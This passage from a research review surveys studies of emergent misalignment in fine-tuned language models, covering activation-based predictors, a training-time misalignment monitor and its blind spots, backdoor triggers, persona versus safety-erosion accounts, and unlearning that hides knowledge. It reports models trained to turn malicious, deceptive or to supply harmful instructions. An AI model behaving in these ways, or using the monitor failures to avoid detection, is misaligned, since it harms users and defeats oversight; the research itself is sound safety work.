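Bakman and colleagues offer a possible mechanism. Their models carried behaviour from a setting where it was appropriate into one where it was wrong. Before fine-tuning, the models represented prompts from the two settings very similarly, and fine-tuning shifted both sets of representations in similar directions. When the researchers moved a prompt's activation along the shift seen in the training prompts, the feature for the misaligned behaviour became active. The behaviour was also highly localised. After training on animal breeding, 29 to 51% of answers about gender equality were misaligned, compared with at most 2% on the usual emergent misalignment questions.

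### Small changes to a prompt

Distance predicts the behaviour much less well across different versions of the same question. Li's team added one or a few random tokens to the end of each of the eight standard questions, which leaves the meaning almost unchanged. The evil score still had an average spread of 52 to 74 points across versions of a question, depending on the model. The team also tried paraphrases.

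They compared three predictors of this variation. One was distance, and another was the position of the activation along a misalignment direction like the one from Soligo's team. For the third, they fitted a new direction v to the original model's activations by minimising

average of ((x − c)·v − evil score)² + α|v|²

over the 822 chatbot prompts. The second term, with its weight α, discourages large values in v. Here x and c come from activations averaged over an answer instead of the last token of the prompt. The table gives the rank correlations with the evil score. A useful distance measure would have a strongly negative correlation, and a useful direction a strongly positive one.

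| Model and training data | Change to the question | Distance | Misalignment direction | Fitted direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, medical advice | added tokens | −0.06 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, medical advice | paraphrase | −0.23 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B, insecure code | added tokens | −0.10 | −0.06 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 27B, insecure code | paraphrase | −0.03 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
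| Qwen3.5-27B, insecure code | added tokens | −0.12 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, insecure code | paraphrase | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.33 |

The fitted direction did best in every case, which shows that the variation is not just noise. But fitting it requires evil scores from the fine-tuned model, so it can't be used before training. It predicts how a model that has already gone wrong will respond to new wording. Distance seems to capture the broad subject and form of a request but miss what makes one wording more dangerous than another.

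### Models told to be evil

A prompt can also make a model malicious. Li's team compared four models trained on insecure code with the same original models under two kinds of prompt, an instruction to be evil and a set of eight examples of evil answers. They used 2,000 chatbot prompts and did not apply the earlier filter.

| How the model became malicious | Average evil score | Average correlation with distance | Range across models |
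|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | 27.7 | −0.75 | −0.86 to −0.64 |
| Instruction to be evil | 49.9 | −0.08 | −0.66 to 0.69 |
| Eight evil examples | 17.5 | 0.43 | −0.01 to 0.77 |

The paper concludes that fine-tuning does not simply give the model a general evil persona. On average, the correlations differ between fine-tuning and prompting, but in Olmo the instruction produced a correlation of −0.66, almost the same as fine-tuning (−0.65). The comparison with examples is also a little unfair, because distances are measured from the centre of the insecure-code data, which the models given examples never saw. If behaviour spreads outwards from examples in a prompt, the relevant centre would be that of the eight examples.

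### Monitoring a model during training

Activations might also reveal misalignment as it develops. OpenAI's toxic persona feature became more active in GPT-4o even with too little bad data to produce misaligned answers, which suggested that an early warning was possible. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* tests this idea on four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

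By contrasting opposite instructions, as for persona vectors, the researchers extracted seven directions from each original model: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. Every ten training steps, they ran the partly trained model on 115 neutral prompts, averaged the activations and measured how far the average had moved along each direction:

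movement along a trait = (average activation now − average activation at the start) · trait direction

They then fitted a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate the misalignment rate from these seven numbers. They trained it on runs from four datasets and tested it on 468 checkpoints (saved stages of training) from runs on three others. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if its misalignment rate exceeded 6%. The random forest missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 5 of the 251 safe ones.

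| Measurements used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Seven main directions of drift in the calibration runs | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Overall size of the activation change | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The random forest missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints when it used seven directions for unrelated qualities such as humour and formality, and 43.9% when it used seven random directions, so the choice of traits clearly helps. The prediction method also matters. A linear model using the seven original trait measurements missed 16.6% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 21.1% of safe ones.

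A matched control makes it less likely that the monitor simply responds to any large change in activations. The researchers trained some models on reckless sports advice and others on good answers to the same questions. In Llama and Qwen, the good answers moved the activations about 70% as far as the reckless ones did, yet no model trained on good answers exceeded a misalignment rate of 0.5%. The monitor missed 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints in this experiment and flagged 0.9% of the safe ones.

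The alarm gave little advance warning. In four of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it went off before the misalignment rate crossed 6%. In sixteen it went off at the same checkpoint, and in the other four it went off later. Its main advantage is that it takes less compute than generating and judging answers at every checkpoint.

The monitor's accuracy also depends on calibration with similar cases. When the researchers removed all harmful-advice datasets from the calibration data, it missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints in the advice runs. When they removed the sports data too, it missed 68%. A monitor calibrated on the four smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model but none in Phi-4. It never raised an alarm in runs that started from an already misaligned model. During longer harmless training, an alarm based only on movement along the main direction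 of drift flagged about 69% of checkpoints, but accounting for the number of training steps almost eliminated these false alarms.

Accurate monitoring also reveals less about the cause than the trait names suggest. Using only honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility led to the same decisions as using all seven traits, but the traits' order of importance in one model was almost unrelated to their order in another. The researchers describe the seven directions as a joint set of coordinates, not as separate measures of seven behaviours.

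### Tracing the behaviour to training examples

A direction can also help to find the examples responsible for a change. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, adapted influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would differ if one example had counted for slightly more or less. The usual version measures the effect on a particular answer. Theirs measures the effect on how far an activation extends along a direction v, such as the one for evil:

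influence = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss on the training example, ∇f is the gradient of the activation's position along v, and H describes the curvature of the loss. Training moves the weights against ∇L, so the score estimates how far training on the example would move the activation along v.

They also derived two approximations that take less compute. Projection difference subtracts the activation on the answer the model would have given anyway from the activation on the training answer, and measures the result along v. The vector filter skips the subtraction. If the training answer's activation measures 7 along v and that of the model's own answer measures 2, the projection difference is 5. If the model's own answer also measures 7, there is little new to learn and the projection difference is 0, but the vector filter still gives 7.

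To test the scores, Kowal and colleagues built four datasets in which half the examples were faulty. They removed the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring examples and retrained the model. On all four datasets, Concept Influence separated damaging from harmless examples better than ordinary influence functions did. Training on only the highest-scoring 10 to 20% of examples could make a model more evil than training on the full dataset. With insecure code, a model trained on the full dataset had an evil score of about 1 out of 100, and models trained on the selected examples had evil scores roughly ten times higher.

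The approximations worked well for medical advice and extreme opinions but not for mistakes in school mathematics. There, the vector filter sometimes failed to find the damaging examples at all, presumably because a wrong calculation doesn't look evil, even if training on it makes the model worse. The gradient methods can detect this effect, but they are slow. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence, 142 seconds with projection difference and 57 seconds with the vector filter.

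The vector filter did best on a collection of conversations written by volunteers. Training a Qwen2 base model on all of it raised its conversation score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the filter rated safest gave the same conversation score and an evil score of 0.8.

Retraining shows that the selected examples cause more of the behaviour, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. It doesn't show that they do so by moving the model along v. To test that, the researchers would have to block movement along v during training and check whether the same examples lost their effect.

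### Predicting a change without explaining it

Broad behaviour can also be predicted without measuring activations. In *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a language model read samples of the training data and rated how strongly and broadly they encouraged misbehaviour. A simple statistical model combined these ratings with how often each kind of failure had appeared in other training runs and in the target model before fine-tuning. On new datasets and stronger models, its predictions of which failures would increase had a ROC AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.48 to 0.65 for leading language models that were simply asked for a forecast. The test used multiple-choice questions, so these figures are not comparable with those for activation methods, but they show that a forecast can be good without identifying a mechanism.

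Narrow training cannot simply make a model equally malicious everywhere, because its effect weakens as prompts become less similar to the training data, as measured by the original model's activations. This distance result fits the overlap account well but is harder to derive from the inference account, unless what the model learns about the assistant's character is tied to particular kinds of request.

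But the distance depends only on the training prompts, not the answers. A dataset with the same medical questions and good answers would have the same centre, so each test prompt's distance from it would be unchanged. Distance can therefore indicate where a change will be strongest, but not whether it will be for the worse or which kinds of harm it will involve.

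## Is the change a new persona, a loss of safety training, or several different things?

A prompt's distance from the training data helps predict where a fine-tuned model will misbehave, but does not show what has changed in the model. Some researchers think narrow training makes the model imitate a worse character. Others think it undoes part of the earlier safety training, or damages the model's ability to portray characters at all. Some also doubt that one description fits every model and dataset.

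### The assistant as one character among many

According to the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, a language model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, because predicting what people write requires some model of what they believe and want. Later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished model behaves. One can predict the effect of a training example by asking what sort of character would give that answer to that request. Someone who slips vulnerabilities into code might be malicious or sarcastic, and either trait would show in other conversations too.

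The strictest version treats fine-tuning as Bayesian updating on the Assistant's character. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the Assistant is initially careful with probability 99% and malicious with probability 1%. A careful assistant would write a certain piece of insecure code 1% of the time and a malicious one 50% of the time. After one such example, the probability of malice is

(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 34%

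and after two it is 96%. If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters might supply it 90% of the time, and the probability of malice would stay at 1%. Marks and colleagues think this version is somewhat too strong, but it shows why the same code can teach different lessons under different requests.

The persona account also covers cases unrelated to safety. Marks and colleagues cite a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as if it were living in the 19th century. A loss of safety training could not explain that. The internal evidence for the account includes the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o, but Marks and colleagues warn that such evidence may be skewed. Features that a model reuses from pre-training may be easier to interpret than those it learns later, so they would be overrepresented among the features researchers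 find.

Behaviour unlike that of any person or fictional character would count against the persona selection model. Marks and colleagues discuss a model that contradicts itself about whether 3 + 5 = 8, and suggest that it is trying to portray the Assistant but doing it badly. This explanation is plausible for arithmetic, but the persona selection model becomes very hard to refute if researchers can explain every inconsistency this way. Emergent misalignment has such inconsistencies too. Some misaligned models describe themselves as aligned, and fine-tuned models and models told to be evil misbehave on different prompts.

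### Bad character compared with bad advice

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, tried to separate the effects of training on a bad character from those of training on mere errors. They had GPT-5 answer questions about health, careers and car maintenance in three roles: an evil assistant, a sycophantic one and one that confidently makes things up. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on these answers, or on ordinary incorrect advice.

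The evil answers caused far more misalignment than the incorrect advice, which caused almost none. The incorrect advice also lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The evil answers hardly affected those scores, so a model can become malicious without becoming less knowledgeable.

This is weaker evidence about emergent misalignment than it first appears. GPT-5 was instructed to write answers that focus on inflicting harm and causing suffering, so the models learned from open malice. The experiment shows that training on open malice generalises more readily than training on errors, but it doesn't show that errors generalise by implying malice. The incorrect advice also barely produced any emergent misalignment, although similar data strongly misaligned GPT-4o. One reason may be the strict judge, which counted answers as misaligned only if they showed a clear intent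 to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

Su and colleagues also trained the models to be evil only when a trigger phrase came before the question. They used 500 malicious examples with the trigger and 500 benign ones without it, and the evil trait stayed near its normal level unless the trigger appeared. In other tests, they wrote harmful requests in a style that suited the evil character. The models trained on evil answers gave usable harmful instructions 76 to 81% of the time, compared with 0 to 1% before training.

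When these requests succeeded, the model's activations were much further along an evil persona vector than when it was asked directly for the same kind of help and did not give it. Su and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational, and they don't claim that character is the only hidden variable. A sharper test would train a model on wrong answers that plainly come from a well-meaning but mistaken author. If those answers caused as much malice as unexplained bad advice, the inference about character would not explain the malice.

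### Erosion of earlier safety training

Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues that pre-training leaves a model able to produce harmful text, that assistant training suppresses this behaviour, and that training on insecure code weakens the suppression. Giordani compared the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with the assistant version and with the assistant after training on insecure code. The base model and the model trained on insecure code gave similar probabilities to an answer expressing a wish to kill dangerous humans, while the assistant gave it a much lower probability.

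To look for the same reversal internally, Giordani ran the models on the insecure-code examples and calculated, at each layer,

alignment direction = average activation in the assistant − average activation in the base model

In early layers, the misaligned model was about as far along this direction as the assistant. In deeper layers, it drifted back towards the base model. Giordani interprets the drift as erosion of what assistant training had added. However, Giordani measured the misaligned model on the same code it had been trained to write, so some of the drift may reflect familiarity with the text. The comparison did not include a model trained on secure code, which would have helped to rule this out.

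Giordani argues that the effect is broad because assistant training changes activations in similar ways for different kinds of harmful text. The second most important direction of change for insecure code closely matched the most important one for toxic answers. If restraint against both depends on a shared direction, weakening it by training on insecure code could also make the model's conversation toxic. The hypothesis is reasonable, but Giordani did not test it by ablating the shared direction or steering along it.

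Giordani also compared the training gradients for insecure code and for the same code requested for educational purposes. Gradients from the two datasets were often perpendicular or opposed, which suggests that the request changes what the model learns. But Giordani subtracted an average from the gradients before comparing them, and this can create opposition if the average covers both datasets. For example, the gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are exactly opposite. Nadaf measured the first training step and found a large shared effect and a small difference, which makes true opposition less likely.

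Narrow training mostly doesn't make models more willing to carry out harmful requests, which suggests that it doesn't simply remove safety training. Owain Evans, a member of Betley's team, reports in the talk *Emergent Misalignment* that misaligned models express harmful views while still refusing harmful requests. Rao and colleagues found no strong effect on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of such requests. Domingues and colleagues found that the average change in refusal rate ranged from a fall of 6.3 percentage points to a rise of 3.8 across eight models.

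Models with little safety training to lose can also become misaligned, as Wang's team found with a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Joel Schreiber and Ariel Goldstein found that two base models, from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, became more misaligned after training on insecure code than on secure code, though the difference was significant in only one of two runs for each model.

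Misalignment can appear without any change to the weights. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) put narrow harmful examples in the prompt instead of training on them. Two examples were sometimes enough to cause misalignment, and 16 produced misalignment rates of 1 to 24%, depending on the model and subject. Telling the models to put safety first reduced the rate. Prompts can evidently override safe behaviour without undoing the training behind it, although prompting may not work in the same way as fine-tuning.

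The best evidence for erosion is Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that models with better initial alignment deteriorated more, even after accounting for model size. Together with the persistent refusals, this suggests that narrow training may weaken the assistant's usual good conduct while leaving its trained refusals mostly in place.

### Getting worse at keeping characters apart

Training might also damage the model's ability to portray characters in general, including the Assistant. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, tested this on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models. Each model played 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants, and answered a 30-item questionnaire about moral values as each one. It rated every item from 0 to 5, ten times over. Costa and Vicente used two summary measures:

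- Susceptibility is the standard deviation of the characters' average ratings on an item, averaged over items. It is high when different characters give different answers.
- Robustness is 1 divided by the average standard deviation of repeated ratings by the same character on the same item. It is high when a character's answers are stable.

After training on insecure code, the models chose extreme ratings more often. Susceptibility rose by 70% on average and robustness fell by 75%. The table compares some of these changes with those after training on secure code.

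| Measure | Before training | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's extreme ratings, moral questionnaire | 19% | 48% | 73% |
| GPT-4o's extreme ratings, personality questionnaire | 29.8% | 27.1% | 60.4% |
| Average fall in robustness, four models | – | 60% | 75% |

Much of the instability also appears after harmless training, so instability alone is a poor sign of emergent misalignment. The size of the variation differs more clearly. When a character's repeated answers varied, they usually differed by a single point after training on secure code, but often by two or more after training on insecure code. General confusion does not seem to explain the results, because none of the four models showed a detectable drop in MMLU accuracy, and GPT-4o answered all 300 questions correctly in a simple number-lookup task with the same response format.

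The rise in susceptibility does not fit the word "collapse" very well. If two characters' average ratings on an item move from 2 and 3 to 0 and 5, their standard deviation rises from 0.5 to 2.5, and the characters look more distinct. Costa and Vicente interpret the rise as a loss of nuance that leaves each character with all-or-nothing opinions. The data are compatible with that interpretation, but also with a general tendency to choose extreme numbers.

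They therefore looked inside one of the Qwen models. They recorded its activations for 1,000 character descriptions and calculated the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions carry the variation between characters:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance along one of the principal directions. Two directions with variances of 4 and 4 give a ratio of 64/32 = 2, while variances of 7 and 1 give 64/50 = 1.28. Moving all the characters equally far towards malice would leave the ratio unchanged. At the final layer, the ratio fell by 10.5% after insecure code, about 7 percentage points more than after secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference was about half a percentage point. These results come from one training run per dataset and do not show that the narrowing causes misaligned answers.

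Costa and Vicente challenge the persona account most directly by having three of the original models play toxic characters, such as a vengeful prison guard. In these roles, the models gave care and fairness low ratings. The misaligned models, answering as themselves, still rated both highly and raised their ratings for other values. They did not answer like any of the eight toxic characters tested, although a deceptive character might also claim to value fairness.

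Costa and Vicente propose testing the collapse account by training a model on harmful data while penalising changes in how it answers as other characters. If the assistant still became malicious, collapse would not be necessary for emergent misalignment. They have not run this experiment. They think collapse can accompany a shift towards a darker character, and they do not treat it as a replacement for that explanation.

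### Different faults behind the same rate

All these accounts assume a change with enough unity to deserve one explanation. EMERGE, the benchmark that Domingues and colleagues built, gives some reason to doubt this. It has 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours, and it compares each fine-tuned model with its own starting point:

shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

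Dividing by the largest possible increase makes the behaviours easier to compare, but it magnifies changes in behaviours that were already common. A rise from 60% to 80% gives a shift of 0.5, while a rise from 2% to 22% gives only 0.2. Deception increased in every model and had the largest shift for nine of the thirteen datasets, but its rate was already 46 to 70% before training.

Susceptibility to misalignment varied between models, from an average shift of 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen's shift may be small partly because the LoRA set-up did not modify an important part of its unusual architecture. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of ability, which may account for some of its larger shift.

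Differences between behaviours matter more for the internal explanations. The usual eight-question misalignment rate explained 76 to 79% of the variation in abusive content, invented facts and hostility to humans, but only 43% in sycophancy and 28% in deception. Training on deliberately wrong mathematics produced an average misalignment rate of 0.00 but shifted the deception score by 0.31. Some of that shift could reflect lost knowledge, since the benchmark measures deception by comparing responses with reference answers.

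These results suggest that a direction or feature chosen by its effect on one average score may not account for every kind of misalignment. If most of a model's misaligned answers express hostility to humans, the average difference between its bad and good answers will mainly represent hostility. Ablating that direction could bring the misalignment rate to zero while leaving deception unchanged. Researchers could check by repeating the ablation and measuring all eight behaviours. If one direction reduced them all, the different profiles would be expressions of a common cause, but otherwise the model's misalignment would need several explanations.

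The profiles alone cannot settle this. The same malicious persona might lie in one model and threaten people in another because the models had different tendencies before fine-tuning. Domingues and colleagues also trained only one model for each combination of starting model and dataset, so some of the variation between profiles may come from chance differences between training runs.

### How stable is the effect?

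Schreiber and Goldstein found another sign of separate processes. They tested models on sentence completions about subjects such as violence and power, and on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. After training on code, 15 combinations of model and random seed got worse on at least one test, but only 5 got worse on both. Untruthfulness also followed progress on the coding task more closely than general misalignment did.

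All twelve models trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, and stopping early could not prevent this without losing more than 10% of the narrow skill. Early stopping usually worked with code, which is why Schreiber and Goldstein describe emergent misalignment as a result of overtraining. The medical results make this a poor general description. The two datasets may involve different mechanisms, or the test may be closer to medical advice than to code, since it includes questions about human safety.

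The apparent delay with code also depends on how the study defines the start of misalignment, which is the first significant difference from a model trained on secure code. A small early change could therefore go unnoticed. Internal features can change before misaligned behaviour appears, as the toxic persona feature did in GPT-4o, so measuring them at every checkpoint would show whether the late misalignment has a late cause.

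Rao and colleagues raise a broader doubt about internal signatures. Turner's team had reported that a small LoRA adapter turns sharply during training at about the time misalignment appears. To look for this turn, Rao's team took the adapter's weights v at three points and calculated

cos(v five steps earlier − v now, v five steps later − v now)

The measure of how sharply the adapter turns during training is −1 for a straight line, 0 for a right-angled turn and 1 for a complete reversal. It spiked near step 200 during the first round of training on bad financial advice, but misalignment did not rise at the same time. Later rounds of training on good and bad advice produced many peaks that did not match the model's behaviour either. A sharp turn in the adapter is therefore not a reliable sign of emergent misalignment.

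Rao's team concludes that the phenomenon is brittle, partly because the model's apparent immunity after safe training disappeared once they equalised answer lengths. Nadaf replies that the length difference was in the team's own realignment data. This is a fair objection to the broader conclusion, because Rao's team generated the safe answers themselves, and the first round of bad advice caused misalignment before the model saw any safe answers. The length problem undermines claims about how easily training reverses misalignment, but not the evidence that narrow training causes it.

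### When both sets of features change

Vetter and colleagues found both the changes expected from a new persona and those expected from a loss of safety training in four open-weight models. Features for jailbreak characters, sarcasm, deception and manipulation rose, while features related to safety and the assistant's identity fell. OpenAI had found a similar combination in GPT-4o.

A made-up example shows why this does not decide between the accounts. Suppose each character's probability is proportional to e raised to its score, and the assistant scores 5 while a villain and a poet each score 1.

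| Change | Assistant | Villain | Poet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Villain's score rises to 5 | 49.5% | 49.5% | 0.9% |
| Assistant's score falls to 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Strengthening the villain and weakening the assistant both make the villain more likely and the assistant less likely. But strengthening the villain also makes the poet less likely, whereas weakening the assistant makes every other character more likely, including harmless ones like the poet.

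Weakening the assistant feature in GPT-4o rarely made its answers malicious, so the steering results fit better with fine-tuning strengthening a malicious persona than with it weakening the assistant persona. A weaker assistant persona may still make it easier for a malicious one to control the model's answers.

Neither account easily explains why the model continues to refuse harmful requests. A thoroughly evil assistant should comply with them, as should one that had lost its safety training. The most likely explanation is that refusal depends partly on a separate mechanism that responds to the request and is mostly unaffected by narrow training on innocent questions. If so, neither "a new persona" nor "lost safety training" describes the whole model, and researchers need to measure refusals separately when they test what a persona feature controls.

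## Do the findings hold for other kinds of training and other kinds of change?

Most of the internal evidence comes from models that researchers fine-tuned briefly on bad advice or insecure code. Developers train real assistants on far more varied data, and fine-tuning can also give a model false beliefs, preferences or habits unrelated to malice. If emergent misalignment is one case of a more general effect, comparing a model's activations before and after training should reveal those changes too.

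### Reading the subject of the training from unrelated text

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, for example about baking cakes, from invented documents. Six had learned bad medical, financial or sports advice, and six had been trained to play a game in which they gave hints about a secret word. The last had learned a preference for cats from sequences of numbers, a case of subliminal learning, in which a trait passes from one model to another through unrelated data.

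The team ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. For each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's middle-layer activation from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the result over the samples. The web text had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, so any meaning in the average difference must come from a change that persists in unrelated contexts.

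One way to read the difference is to use the logit lens, which Wang's team used to help interpret features, to see which output tokens the difference favours. Suppose the difference is (1, 2, 0) and the vocabulary has only three tokens, with the output vectors (1, 2, 1) for "stocks", (0, 1, 2) for "the" and (1, −1, 3) for "poem". Leaving out a normalisation step, the dot products of the difference with these vectors are 5, 2 and −1, which correspond to probabilities of about 95%, 5% and 0.2%, so the difference favours "stocks".

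Patchscope uses the model's own later layers to translate the difference into tokens. The researchers write a prompt that repeats each of several words after an arrow and ends with a placeholder. They insert a multiple of the difference at the placeholder, and the model tends to continue the pattern with a token that matches the difference. Patchscope worked better than the logit lens here. Depending on the model and the type of training, 20 to 80% of its top 20 tokens were relevant to the training subject at the most informative position. The tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments" for a model trained on risky financial advice, and "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" for the cat-loving model.

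Minder and colleagues also used the difference to steer the fine-tuned models' answers to 20 everyday requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model with a preference for cats wrote about coffee for cat lovers. Steered answers generally resembled the training data in content and format, except in the subliminal case, where the training data were only numbers.

### An agent that guesses what a model has learned

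A researcher who already knows what a model has learned can easily see it in a list of tokens. To avoid this, Minder and colleagues gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5 that had not been told the answer. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to the original and fine-tuned models. Another model graded the agent's description of the training from 1 to 5, where 2 meant roughly the right subject and 4 or 5 required specific details. For comparison, the researchers gave other agents only the models' ordinary answers.

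| What the agent could use | Prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and steered answers | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences and steered answers | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The internal results clearly helped, even compared with an agent that could send ten times as many prompts. But they revealed the subject of the change better than its breadth, and knowing that a model has learned about stocks does not explain why it would also praise a dictator. For a model trained on bad advice, an agent could earn a score of 2 by identifying either the subject or that the advice was bad. With no prompts allowed, the agents reliably detected the bad training data or odd behaviour in only three of the six bad-advice models.

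### Why these traces are so easy to read

Minder and colleagues suspected a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns the same subject, a model can lower its loss by shifting its activations towards that subject all the time. To test this, they ran both models on the same text and moved the fine-tuned model back to the original model's position along the average difference:

new activation = h − (h·r)r + (h₀·r)r

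Here h is the fine-tuned model's activation, h₀ is the original model's, and r is the average difference scaled to length 1. If h extends 7 units along r and h₀ extends 2, the new activation extends 2 units along r and otherwise equals h.

In three small models trained on false facts, removing the shift made the training documents harder to predict, so the shift had been helping with the narrow task. In the Qwen and Llama models, removing it also made ordinary web text easier to predict, which is what overfitting would produce. In the Gemma model, the effect on web text was no larger than that of a control, which used the difference between the model's own activations at two random tokens. This is a better control than a random direction because the model is more likely to use such a difference in its computation.

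The constant shift looks like a real counterpart of the weight b in the earlier worked example, which affected every prompt because nothing in the narrow data penalised it. The example also implies that adding unrelated data should shrink the shift, and it did. When the team added web text to 40,000 documents containing false facts, even a tenth as much web text as training documents substantially weakened the traces, and with equal amounts no agent averaged a grade above 2. The models could still learn the false facts, though usually less well, and the loss was largest in Llama 3.2 1B.

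Broader training left much weaker traces than narrow training. Ordinary chat training left few or none, and training on a specialised but more varied subject left partial ones. When the team compared five fine-tuned assistants with their base models, the difference also included all the assistant training, but the agents still identified the narrow subject about as well as before.

Minder and colleagues warn that narrowly trained models may be unrealistic test cases for interpretability. The warning also applies to emergent misalignment, whose best-known model organisms were trained on thousands of examples with one subject and one format. A persona feature may therefore stand out more in them than it would after ordinary training. Its steering effects would still be real, but a similar feature could be much harder to find in a commercial model.

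### The same habit, trained in different ways

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether the training method affects how readable a change is when the behaviour stays the same. They taught small OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 models one of three harmless habits: believing false facts about cakes, favouring Italian food, or mentioning submarines when the conversation turned to military matters. They used seven training methods and adjusted the learning rate and amount of data so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. On held-out prompts, nearly all the rates were within six percentage points of a reference model's.

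In the most realistic method, the researchers built the habit into the model's original assistant training by repeating OLMo's direct preference optimisation with part of the original data changed to fit the habit. The other six methods added the habit after assistant training, as in nearly all studies of emergent misalignment. The researchers also trained more models on answers from the first set of models. They always paired models from different families to avoid subliminal learning, which depends on the two models having the same starting point.

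The researchers then tried to identify each habit using the logit lens, a variant of it that corrects for differences between layers, steering, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The results varied widely between models that behaved alike. A habit was often harder to identify when it was built into the original training, and usually much harder when the model learned it from another model's answers. No other training method made habits consistently easier or harder to identify across habits, model families and interpretability tools.

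All these models had about one billion parameters, and none was emergently misaligned, so it is unclear how far the result applies to malicious personas. But it shows that a behaviour can be as strong when its internal signal is weak as when the signal is clear. Failing to find a persona feature in a commercially trained model would therefore be poor evidence that the model had not changed.

### Old neurons in fine-tuned models

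An average difference does not show which parts of the network produce it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, looked for those parts among the MLP neurons. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the residual stream. Unlike sparse autoencoder features, neurons are part of the model, so researchers can compare them before and after fine-tuning without training another network.

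Many researchers stopped trying to interpret single neurons because the same neuron often activates on unrelated texts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap argue that a neuron's output can be more consistent than the inputs that activate it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the token "John" both in texts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

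They then compared each neuron in fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the base model. The fine-tuned models included cases of emergent misalignment, subliminal learning and backdoors (behaviours that appear only after a trigger). They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions neurons acquired in pre-training, and report that neurons help an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

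Fine-tuning can reuse a neuron's existing function in a new context or give the neuron a new function. Suppose a neuron adds a vector that makes insults more likely, and fine-tuning raises its activation on medical questions from 0.1 to 3. This is reuse if the vector is unchanged. If the vector now makes bad dosages more likely, the neuron has acquired a new function.

Some reuse of existing neurons is almost inevitable, because fine-tuning usually changes the weights so little that each neuron's vector stays nearly the same. Shone and Dunlap also found that neurons' vectors can steer a model about as well as directions obtained by training. This supports reuse, since it shows that existing neurons can produce large changes in behaviour, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning produces the broad change through them. For emergent misalignment, the most convincing test would be to label the neurons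 before the narrow training, predict from the labels which kinds of misbehaviour will appear, and then restore the original activations of the neurons that changed most.

Evidence from ordinary chat training supports the same conclusion. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues found in *Feature Drift* that sparse autoencoders trained on base models can also reconstruct the activations of the chat versions. They argue that fine-tuning changes how often and how strongly existing features activate, rather than creating new features. This would also explain why features can change a lot after ordinary fine-tuning while the raw activations hardly change. But good reconstruction does not rule out new directions, since an autoencoder can represent them as mixtures of old ones.

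Shone and Dunlap also applied the neuron comparison to unlearning, in which developers train a model to forget hazardous knowledge, here about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the methods that generalised well seemed to work somewhat like a backdoor. Like the refusals that survive narrow training, this result suggests that a model's behaviour can change a great deal while much of what underlies it stays the same.

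### Old bird names and hidden triggers

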